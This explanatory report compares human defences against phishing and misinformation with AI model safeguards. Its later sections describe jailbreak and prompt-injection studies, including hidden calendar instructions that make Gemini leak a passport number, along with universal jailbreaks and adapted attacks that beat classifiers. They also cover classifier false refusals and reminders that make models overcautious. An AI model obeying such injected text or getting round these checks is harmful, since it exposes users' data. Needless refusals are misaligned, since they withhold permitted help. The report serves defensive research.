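Inoculation effects described as "durable" have usually lasted between a few days and a month. Debiasing games and videos have reduced bias for two or three months on questionnaires, and possibly for seven weeks on a realistic decision. Both last longer than a single accuracy prompt, which is unlikely to work for much more than a day. But many experiments measure only the immediate result. For example, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, compared experts' and students' scores before and after a 40-minute session and found that it reduced bias in both groups.

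Much longer training may produce much longer effects. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied 397 American undergraduates. Some took a semester-long critical thinking class, and the others took different philosophy classes. The critical thinking teachers began with easy cases that led students to accept a rule, such as not inferring a cause from a correlation alone. They gave students a rhyme to remember it by: "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls." For the rest of the semester, students practised recognising when the rule applied, in problems that mixed it with other rules.

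Sixteen months after the class ended, the trained students were still less prone to four of the five biases it covered. The effects were larger than 0.8 standard deviations, and the final survey used new questions. Students also took a test at the start of the semester, which helps show that the trained group was not simply better at reasoning to begin with. But the researchers did not assign students to classes at random, and a survey about reasoning may have reminded them of what they had learned. The class also did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely.

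## What happens when prompts and training are compared or combined?

When researchers tested email warnings and embedded training in the same company, the warnings cut clicks on phishing links by about two-thirds and the training did not help. But a warning can appear only if something recognises the attack in time. In many telephone frauds nothing can, so people have to rely on what they have learned.

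### Warnings and lessons in the same workforce

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes the 15-month trial whose disappointing result on training was mentioned earlier. Between July 2019 and October 2020, a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A third saw no warning. Another third saw a short warning above each simulated email that it looked suspicious. The rest saw a longer warning that also included reasons, such as a link whose visible address did not match its real one.

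The company also split the employees a second way, with half seeing a lesson page if they fell for an email, for example by entering a password, and the other half seeing no lesson. The table shows the trial's totals as rates per 100 emails. The rates for lessons are averages over people with and without warnings.

| Group | Clicks | Passwords entered or other dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10.1 | 7.6 |
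| Short warning | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Detailed warning | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| No lesson | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Lesson page | 6.1 | 4.6 |

The detailed warning was not clearly better than the short one. People seem to have needed the alert more than the explanation, as with Chrome's redesigned connection warning.

However, the trial tested the warnings under favorable conditions. In the groups that saw them, warnings appeared on every simulated phishing email and never on a legitimate one. Employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. A real email filter would attach warnings to messages it couldn't clearly classify, so some warnings would be false alarms and some phishing emails would carry no warning.

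The lesson page may have done harm because people misunderstood it. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. These people may have mistaken the lesson for a security screen that had just blocked an attack. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because only 151 employees completed the questionnaire.

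Embedded training is also limited because it starts only after someone has failed. In the whole trial, 3,747 people performed 4,885 dangerous actions, so 77% of these actions were a person's first. Even a perfect lesson after each first mistake could have prevented only the other 23%. That share would be higher in a company without warnings, where people would make more repeat mistakes, but a warning can prevent the first mistake, which embedded training cannot.

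Lain and colleagues report the totals for warnings and lessons separately, so it remains unknown whether trained people respond better to warnings. The trial could have shown this, because the company tested every combination of warning and lesson.

### Is it the lesson or the reminder?

In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) used a later trial at a Swiss company with around 60,000 employees to investigate why embedded training sometimes works. They followed 4,554 employees who each received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks in 2021.

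Some employees who entered a password saw a lesson page immediately. Others instead got an email from the IT department the next morning, copied to their manager, saying they had failed a test and would have to take training if they failed another. A third group got both the lesson and the email. The control group got neither, and nobody told them they had failed.

The table covers people who entered a password at least once, and shows how many of them did so again.

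| Response to a mistake | Entered a password on two emails | On all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Email from IT | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 13.3% | 0.7% |

Each response reduced repeat mistakes compared with no response. But the email worked at least as well alone, with no clear gain from adding the lesson. Both the lesson and the email remind people about phishing, so Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder.

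Interviews with 25 employees support this conclusion. Almost all who had seen the lesson page said they had not gone through it, and several closed it as soon as they realised the email had been a test. They valued the occasional reminder to be alert.

However, the benefit of the lesson page comes mostly from the small number of people who failed all three tests, about ten in the control group and one in the lesson group. The email from IT was also a threat, so people may have become more careful because their manager was watching. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested a reminder without a lesson or a threat.

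If the benefit is a few weeks of alertness, it should be smaller in trials with longer gaps between emails. Lain and colleagues suggest this as one reason some earlier studies found no improvement. The trials described so far fit this pattern. Lessons clearly helped when the next email came about two weeks later, helped slightly at the Californian hospitals, where emails were a month apart, and did not help in the 15-month trial, where they were about two months apart. The companies, emails and lessons also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

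Employers can also remind people about phishing without tricking them. Lain and colleagues propose replacing surprise tests with drills, in which people receive an email labelled as a phishing exercise and practise reporting it. They compare this to fire drills, which employers now usually schedule.

### Comparisons on misinformation

Researchers have usually tested defences against misinformation in separate experiments with different headlines, which makes the results hard to compare. In *Combating misinformation*, Fazio and colleagues tested nine of these defences in one experiment with 33,233 Americans, using the same mix of true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. A wide variety of the defences improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share.

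This is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine the nine methods, because they work in different ways. But the experiment measured immediate effects, and a lesson people have just finished also acts as a reminder, so the results make training look more effective than it is.

A smaller experiment, *Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023), compared warning tags on false claims with explanations of why each claim was false. People who saw the tags went from judging 40% of false claims correctly to 72%, while those who saw explanations went from 41% to 77%. The researchers expected the effect of explanations to last longer because they gave people reasons to remember, but at a later test they were no more effective than the tags. The analysis covered only 215 people and a delay of about 48 hours, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

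### Reminders that prolong a fact-check

Prompts and teaching may work best together when people have learned something but no longer think of it. Chae, Groeling and Song (2026), in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, tested this in two experiments with 6,983 people in total. In the first, reading fact-checks of claims about politicians changed Americans' beliefs immediately, but most of the effect was gone two weeks later.

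The second experiment used two misleading claims: that Kamala Harris hoped to take funding away from the police, and that Donald Trump intended to cut Medicare. After reading the fact-checks, some participants received reminders to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, without the fact-checks being repeated. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the effect of a fact-check weakened after five to seven days, but people who got reminders were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks.

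*Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from the group behind the experiments, attributes the fading to attention. People may still have remembered the correction, but it was no longer at the top of their minds. In the three-country label experiment described earlier, an accuracy prompt likewise helped only when a "False" label gave people something to notice.

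The boosters for inoculation videos seemed to work differently, since explaining the lesson again helped more than repeating the warning. This may be because people only have to remember a single fact from a fact-check, but have to apply a skill from an inoculation lesson to new posts. A reminder can bring back the fact, but it may not restore a half-forgotten skill.

It is also unclear how widely the result on fact-checks applies. The reminders concerned the same two claims, so a platform's general message about accuracy might do less. The effects of corrections also fade at different speeds. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom whose effects were still detectable after two weeks, and others about COVID-19 whose effects disappeared within weeks.

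### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example that borrows several figures from real studies, attackers send 1,000 lures, 100 of which would succeed if nothing stopped them. A browser recognises 80% of the phishing sites, and people heed 82% of its warnings, as Chrome users did in 2013. The warnings stop about 66 of the 100 (0.80 × 0.82 × 100). Training that lowers the failure rate from 10% to 8.3%, matching the 1.7-point gain in the hospital trial, stops 17.

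Warnings stop another 0.82 lures for each additional percentage point of sites the browser recognises. Training stops 17, so warnings match it when the browser recognises about 21% of the sites (17 ÷ 0.82). The table shows what happens if one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Warnings stop | Training stops | Detection rate at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 66 | 17 | 21% |
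| The browser recognises only 41% of sites | 34 | 17 | 21% |
| People heed only 55% of warnings | 44 | 17 | 31% |
| Training cuts failures by 12%, its relative effect in the hospital trial | 66 | 12 | 15% |
| Training ends and its effect fades over six months | 66 | 4 | 5% |

The 41% is Chrome's result in the November 2025 browser test. The 55% comes from the phone experiment, in which students saw the same warning several times a day for three weeks. That makes it a pessimistic figure for a browser warning, which people see much less often.

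The last row gives the average for the year after the training ends, assuming the effect falls steadily to zero over the first six months. This fading does not apply while the programme continues, because the hospital sent an email every month and its average already reflects any forgetting between emails.

Suppose an employer uses both defences and neither changes how well the other works. Training reduces the 100 successful lures to 83, and warnings stop about 54 of those, leaving 29. Warnings alone would leave 34. Training stops 17 lures by itself but only about 6 more when warnings are already in place, because many of the people it protects would have heeded the warning anyway.

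The real gain from combining them could be larger or smaller. If training helped only with lures that the warnings fail to stop, it would stop another 17, and about 17 would still succeed. If it helped only people who would have heeded a warning anyway, it would add nothing. If a misleading lesson page raised failures by 27%, as the one in the 15-month trial seems to have done, 44 lures would succeed, 10 more than with warnings alone.

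### Warning the people most at risk

Warnings could also do more good, with fewer interruptions, if they went mainly to people who are likely to click. If a warning prevented two-thirds of mistakes, it would prevent 20 for someone who would otherwise fall for 30 of every 100 lures, but only 2 for someone who would fall for 3. Both people lose the same amount of time to each false alarm, so it makes sense to warn the first person on weaker evidence.

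This requires predicting who will click. Hydari and colleagues cite earlier research on such predictions, including a 2021 study by Abbasi and colleagues. Lasting differences between employees explained most of the repeat clicking at the American university, and Hydari and colleagues argue that these differences call for sustained targeting and technical safeguards.

Most dangerous actions in the 15-month trial were a person's first, so an employer that waits for people to fail will identify many of them too late. It could instead use information such as a person's job. In that trial, shop staff and others who mostly used one specialised program fell for more emails than office workers. But job averages are a poor guide to any one person, and employees may object to software that scores how gullible they are. People who rarely see a warning may also come to trust every email without one.

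Employees who recognise phishing can help protect those who don't. In the 15-month trial, staff could report suspicious emails with a button. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing email reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, 8 to 25 of them would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. The company could then add a warning to the other copies or delete them.

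During the last five months of the trial, reports led the researchers to 252 real phishing campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. Automatic checks handled most reports, leaving IT staff only about 1.5 emails a day to check. The researchers did not measure how many people early reports would have saved. Still, this is a promising way to combine skill with warnings, because a few alert employees can be enough. Getting more people to report may be harder, since the promise of a box of chocolates made no clear difference in the six-week trial.

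### When nobody can show a warning

Many fraudulent telephone calls, letters and visits come with no warning. If the detection rate in the worked example is zero, warnings stop nothing, so even weak training works better. Fact-checking has a similar problem on encrypted messaging apps, because the company that runs the app cannot read the messages to label them.

This is the best argument for training, but the evidence for it is indirect. The phishing trials described here tested people with emails, so they do not show whether training helps with a caller who claims to be from the bank. Checking where a link leads is no use on the telephone. A broader rule might carry over better, such as hanging up and ringing the bank on a number one already has. People who follow it need not work out whether the caller is lying.

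The result from the Paris business students is encouraging because their debiasing game seemed to improve a later decision when nothing reminded them of it. Other training has failed even when it took much more effort than reading a web page. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* describes an hour-long, face-to-face media literacy session in India that did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation.

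Protection may also be possible at a later step. A telephone fraudster usually wants the victim to do something, such as transfer money. Her bank cannot hear the call, but it can show a warning when she opens its app or delay the payment.

### When people know better but don't think

Training helps people less if they already know what to look for. One employee in the Swiss interviews could list the usual rules for spotting phishing, yet had fallen for all three emails. Another described clicking "Next, next, next" through a mass of messages. Hydari and colleagues cite research showing that multitasking and a heavy memory load make people much worse at detecting phishing, because the demands of their work leave little attention for security.

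A well-timed prompt suits these people because it does not rely on them to remember the danger. The Swiss interviews cannot show how common such people are, since only 25 of about 200 invited employees took part. But the interviews are consistent with two other results: employees scored well on the German phishing quizzes, and the hospital course had no visible effect on clicking.

By the same reasoning, the inattention account of misinformation supports accuracy prompts, but only for people who can already tell that a headline is doubtful. People who can't tell need a fact-check or a lesson.

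### Autonomy and dependence on platforms

Some people favour training even if prompts work better, because it leaves decisions to the individual. A person who has learned how manipulation works can use that knowledge anywhere, including on messages from the company that runs the platform. In *Empowering Audiences*, a report commissioned by the free speech organisation The Future of Free Speech, Petersen (2023) presents teaching people about misinformation in advance as a way to give them more power.

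The argument has little force against phishing warnings, because hardly anyone wants to give a password to a thief, and people can still click through if they think the browser is wrong. It is stronger against misinformation labels, because somebody has to decide which posts deserve one. *Countering Misinformation* lists intervening in free and legal speech among the field's ethical challenges. An accuracy prompt largely avoids this problem because it labels nothing as false. If the inattention account is right, the prompt also helps people share the truth, as they already want to.

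Training can restrict people's freedom as well. Employers make courses compulsory and send simulated phishing emails that deceive their own staff. Some of the Swiss employees strongly opposed compulsory lessons because they already had too much to do. Whoever writes a lesson on manipulation also decides what counts as manipulation. Concern for autonomy is therefore a reason to prefer defences that people can see, understand and refuse, such as a voluntary course or a warning with a button to continue.

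Another objection is that people who rely on prompts depend on whoever provides them. A platform can withdraw a prompt whenever it likes, as Twitter did after eight weeks with its prompt encouraging quote tweets. People keep what they learn from a lesson, at least for a while.

But large-scale training often depends on platforms too. NSTC's *Information resilience* (2026), an Australian government framework, recommends both accuracy prompts and short videos or games that teach people to recognise deception. It says reaching enough people requires the platforms' cooperation. When researchers advertised inoculation videos on Twitter, few of the people they wanted to reach saw one.

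People might also become worse at judging for themselves if something else always does it for them. There is evidence that people can be helped without learning to judge better. In the shopping experiment, some people obeyed the browser's warning but still believed the phishing email was genuine. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking with an AI system made people less likely to believe false claims but gave them no lasting skill at telling true from false.

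However, these studies do not show that prompts make people worse than they were before, which would mean losing a skill rather than failing to gain one. An employer could test this by giving half its staff email warnings for a year, turning the warnings off, and then comparing how both halves respond to the same phishing emails.

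## How do run-time safeguards and training-time hardening protect AI models?

Developers can guard an AI model while it runs, train it to resist attack, or both. When Google DeepMind tested these defences on its Gemini models in 2025, a short warning in the model's instructions stopped the strongest attack about nine times in ten, while training alone stopped it about one time in twenty. By July 2026, Claude models resisted almost every attack in one test even without extra safeguards, but nobody had adapted the attacks to those models.

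### Human and AI counterparts

The simplest run-time safeguard is a reminder to answer responsibly, placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that companies usually give a chatbot ahead of the user's messages. This resembles an accuracy prompt. The reminder doesn't identify harmful requests, so it can help only if the model can already recognise them.

A screening classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs and outputs. Like the blocklist behind a browser warning, it misses attacks it does not recognise. But it can block an exchange outright, whereas a browser usually lets people click through its warning.

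Adversarial training is the AI counterpart of training people to resist manipulation. Developers show the model attacks along with the right responses and adjust its parameters until it gives those responses. Inoculation lessons for people are similar but use weakened examples of manipulation, while developers use the strongest attacks they can find.

Training a classifier does not change the parameters of the model it guards, so developers can offer the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields must apply for access to Mythos.

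### Reminding a model to be responsible

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of reminders in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. They took the idea from psychology, where self-reminders help people act in a certain way. Before and after the user's message, they reminded ChatGPT to be responsible and not to produce harmful or misleading content.

The researchers combined 58 jailbreaks from a public website with 10 harmful requests, such as writing fake news or a deceptive email. The table shows how often the resulting 580 attacks succeeded.

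| Model | Without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna | 86.7% | 69.6% |

Vicuna's developers had not emphasised human values when they trained it. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder works well only if the model has already learned the relevant values. The same is true of accuracy prompts for people, according to the inattention account.

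The evidence for this is suggestive. The success rate of attacks on Vicuna fell by only 20% in relative terms, compared with 65% to 77% for the other models. But that was a drop of 17 percentage points, larger than for GPT-4 or Llama-2, which had less room to improve. Vicuna was also the only model of its kind in the test.

The reminder had little effect on most ordinary language tasks. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0% correct, came when the model had to say whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Xie and colleagues think the reminder made ChatGPT more cautious, so it chose the neutral answer too often. Accuracy prompts may make people overcautious in a similar way.

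The 67% starting rate overstates how vulnerable ChatGPT was to jailbreaks in general, because the researchers kept only jailbreaks that worked on it more than 20% of the time. They also wrote two attacks meant to get around the reminder, which remained fairly effective against them. The reminder helped much less against an elaborate privacy attack, where it reduced the share of attempts that got ChatGPT to reveal an email address from 93% to 80%.

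These models are long out of date, but reminders still help newer ones. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, shows that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt than with no system prompt.

### Screening questions and answers

A reminder leaves the decision to the model, so an attack that fools the model can still succeed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that adds a separate check. Developers start with a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many questions and answers of each kind. Developers vary the language and style of these examples and use them to train two classifiers.

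One classifier checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), explains that the first can also catch attempts to get around the second.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 jailbreak prompts it had generated automatically. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that could be due to chance. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

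Even a small rise in refusals can consist mostly of false alarms, because few people ask for help with weapons. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were a real attempt, refusing an extra 0.38% of conversations would mean about 38 needless refusals for each real attempt. A developer might accept this, because a needless refusal does far less harm than a working recipe for a chemical weapon.

Automated prompts may be easier to stop than attacks by determined people. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the system and get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question.

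Anthropic points out that the contest helped attackers in two ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them when someone found a weakness. Developers can update classifiers without retraining the model itself.

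### Cheaper and more accurate screening

The original output classifier checked answers without the question, and some harmful answers look harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the question and answer together. This required 50% more compute, so they looked for a way to use it less often.

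Their solution starts with a cheap check called a linear probe. As a model writes each token (a word or part of one), it computes a long list of internal numbers called activations. The probe uses these to estimate the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here p is the estimated probability, a is the list of activations, and w is a list of weights, one for each activation. The term w · a is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The probe learns w and the constant b in training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Running the probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. The system averages the score over successive tokens so that one odd word does not stop an answer.

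If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. A high score from the probe doesn't cause a refusal by itself, so the probe can be oversensitive. When the researchers ran the system on real Claude traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of it for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

They also paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

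| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The most impressive result is the saving in compute. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction from their own exchange classifier to the final system, but that classifier needs a lot of compute. The reduction from the previous generation is about 29-fold.

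The fall in refusals is less certain. The researchers compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their own version of the previous generation had a rate of only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also limited. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but by a rough calculation, chance alone would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. Skilled attackers outside the paid programme had also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version that lacked a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

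The probe and the larger classifier work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored attacks, the pair let fewer through than a pair of ordinary classifiers, even though the probe uses far less compute than either of those. For people, the benefit of combining warnings with training also depends on the two failing in different cases.

Anthropic has accepted more interruptions because its models have become stronger. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. That limit is far above 0.05%, but the 5% figure counts sessions while the 0.05% figure counts queries, and users still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

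### Training against the worst attack

All these safeguards leave the model itself as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training tries to change that. Researchers usually describe its aim with a formula from a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues. Adapted to prompt injection, it is:

min over θ of E [ max over a in A of L(θ, x, a, y) ]

The model's parameters are θ. The task is x, such as summarising an email, and the correct response is y. The text an attacker hides in the material is a, and A is the set of all texts the attacker could use. The loss L measures how far the model's response to the task and the attack is from y. E is the average over the tasks the model is likely to receive.

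In the formula's inner step (the "max"), the attacker chooses the text that does the most damage on each task. The developer chooses the parameters that minimize the average damage (the "min"), knowing that the attacker will respond this way.

This assumes the attacker can tailor the text to each task. In a study of Google's models, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, consider an attacker who knows neither the user's private data nor the conversation so far, and so needs one text that works on as many people as possible. The maximum then moves outside the average:

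min over θ of max over a in A of E [ L(θ, x, a, y) ]

Suppose one attack works on half of all users and a second works only on the other half. An attacker who can tailor the text to each user succeeds every time, while one who must send everyone the same text succeeds half the time.

Nobody can solve either version exactly, because A contains too many texts to check. Developers instead use the best attacks an automated search finds, so the model may remain vulnerable to attacks the search missed.

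To train Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email, then added thousands of attacks that had succeeded. To get examples of correct responses, they gave a Gemini model a warning about private information and used a classifier to discard any response that still obeyed the attacker. The training therefore taught Gemini to respond correctly without the warning.

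### Comparing the defences on Gemini

The researchers had first compared eight run-time defences on the older Gemini 2.0. In the test, a user asked Gemini to summarise a calendar event that contained an attacker's hidden instructions. The attack succeeded if Gemini copied the user's fictitious passport number to a place where the attacker could read it. With no defence, the best attack worked every time. An attack this effective cost less than $10 to develop.

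The table shows the highest success rate of three automated attacks. The researchers developed the attacks against an undefended model for the middle column and against the defence for the last column.

| Defence | Attack not adapted | Attack adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and examples of attacks, placed before the event | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Special markers throughout the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
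| Another model rewords the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the event not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier sees the untrusted text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier sees only the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Attacks adapted to the defence usually succeeded more often, so a test with old attacks can make a defence look better than it is. In two rows the adapted attacks did worse, probably because the defence made it hard for the automated search to measure its progress. A real attacker could use whichever version worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the safer guide.

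The best classifier checked only whether Gemini's action made sense given the user's request. It never received the attacker's text, which made it hard to fool. Hanging up and ringing the bank back protects people in much the same way. But this classifier can fail when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. If a user asks Gemini to forward her work emails, the classifier may not detect that they are going to the wrong address.

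The warning did far better than the explanation with examples, and Shi and colleagues think the main reason is its position. In a separate test on the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, attacks still succeeded 98% of the time when a short description of prompt injection came in the opening instructions, but 63% of the time when it came after the retrieved email. Adding an example lowered the rate further, but instructions placed after the email also made Gemini's summaries of harmless emails worse. The best position seems to depend on the model and the attack, since Xie and colleagues found that a reminder before the user's message protected ChatGPT better than one after it, and that using both worked best.

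A blanket warning could also stop an assistant from sharing private information when the user wants it to, such as a passport number for a flight booking. Shi and colleagues add that the warning and the classifiers may do worse against multi-step attacks, which they did not test.

Adversarial training had mixed results. The table compares Gemini 2.0 without defences to Gemini 2.5 after adversarial training, which included the email tool but not the calendar. Each model faced attacks developed against it.

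| Test | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | First | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Second | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Third | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | First | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Second | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Third | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a relative reduction of just over half. The reduction of about 47% that Shi and colleagues report is in percentage points. Some of the benefit carried over to the calendar, but the strongest attack still worked there almost every time.

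A test using only old attacks would have missed the model's weakness to new ones. On a set of 1,799 prompts, the success rate of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%. Similarly, someone who learns to spot last year's phishing emails may still fall for a new kind.

There was also no version of Gemini 2.5 without this training for comparison, so the effect of the training is uncertain. The effect could be larger than it looks, because the researchers found that better instruction-following sometimes makes models easier to attack. The training did not seem to make Gemini 2.5 less useful, since the model matched other leading models in a public ranking based on users' preferences.

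Finally, the researchers added the warning to the trained Gemini 2.5. The strongest attack on the calendar then succeeded 6.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% for training alone and 10.8% for the warning alone on Gemini 2.0. Most of the protection therefore came from the warning.

The combination still did slightly better than the attack success rate of about 10.2% (0.108 × 0.946) expected if the two defences worked independently. Training may have helped Gemini make better use of the warning, much as the reminder worked better on models that had already learned some values. Or Gemini 2.5 may follow all instructions better, including warnings. Testing the warning on Gemini 2.5 without this training would have helped separate these explanations.

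### Claude and GPT with and without extra safeguards

Newer models have done much better in some tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The evaluation covered Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, as available on 17 July 2026. Both are coding agents, programs that let a model write code and run commands.

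Both products have a mode in which the model acts freely and one in which an automatic check reviews its actions, replacing most requests for human approval. Claude Code calls the second one auto mode. When a probe finds signs of an injection in a web page or file, the system adds a warning to what the model reads. A classifier then checks whether the model's next action fits what the user asked for.

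Trajectory Labs used 72 attack scenarios that it had not shown to Anthropic and ran each one 10 times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

| Models | Without the extra check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 (average) | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The check clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting successful attacks by about two-thirds, from about 137 to 42 out of 720. The three Claude models already resisted nearly every attack in the test. The percentages imply that successful attacks on them fell from a combined 2 in 2,160 attempts to none, which is too small a drop to show that auto mode made any difference.

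The evaluation cannot show how much of that resistance came from adversarial training, because it did not include versions of the models trained without it. It is also a weaker test than the one on Gemini, because Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to any of the models tested.

The gap between the companies may not apply to their full products either. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser tools, without the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

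Developers can improve the automatic check without changing the model. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked auto mode's classifier with synthetic examples of harmful actions by the agent. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the computer systems it was protecting. On attacks new to Anthropic, the updated classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

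System cards show how quickly models' resistance to prompt injection has changed and how much it depends on the test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it credited its progress to both the model and the safeguards around it, but its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called prompt injection "far from a solved problem".

Figures for the next version, Opus 4.6, support this. According to VentureBeat, its February 2026 system card reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

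If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of attacks would succeed within ten tries (1 − 0.822¹⁰). The lower figure after 200 tries suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was weak against others. It also shows that a single-attempt success rate can be misleading when an attacker can keep trying.

By July 2026 the results were much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the Opus 5 system card's finding that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. An attacker who can send the same hidden text to thousands of people could still profit from a 2% success rate.

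## Where does the comparison between people and AI models fail?

People tire of warnings and forget lessons, whereas a classifier does not get worse with repeated use and a model's training does not fade just because time passes. People also differ from one another, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Experiments on people are therefore a poor guide to how long a defence for an AI model will last. The comparison works better for missed attacks, false alarms and attackers who adapt, which are problems for any defence.

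### Approving the fiftieth command

Coding agents often ask users to approve a command before running it. After many requests, people may approve commands without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have identified it as a core vulnerability.

In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study comparing people with auto mode's classifier. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

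Fatigue within the session explains only part of the gap, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rejection rates, 17% and 5%, come from different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve things from the start.

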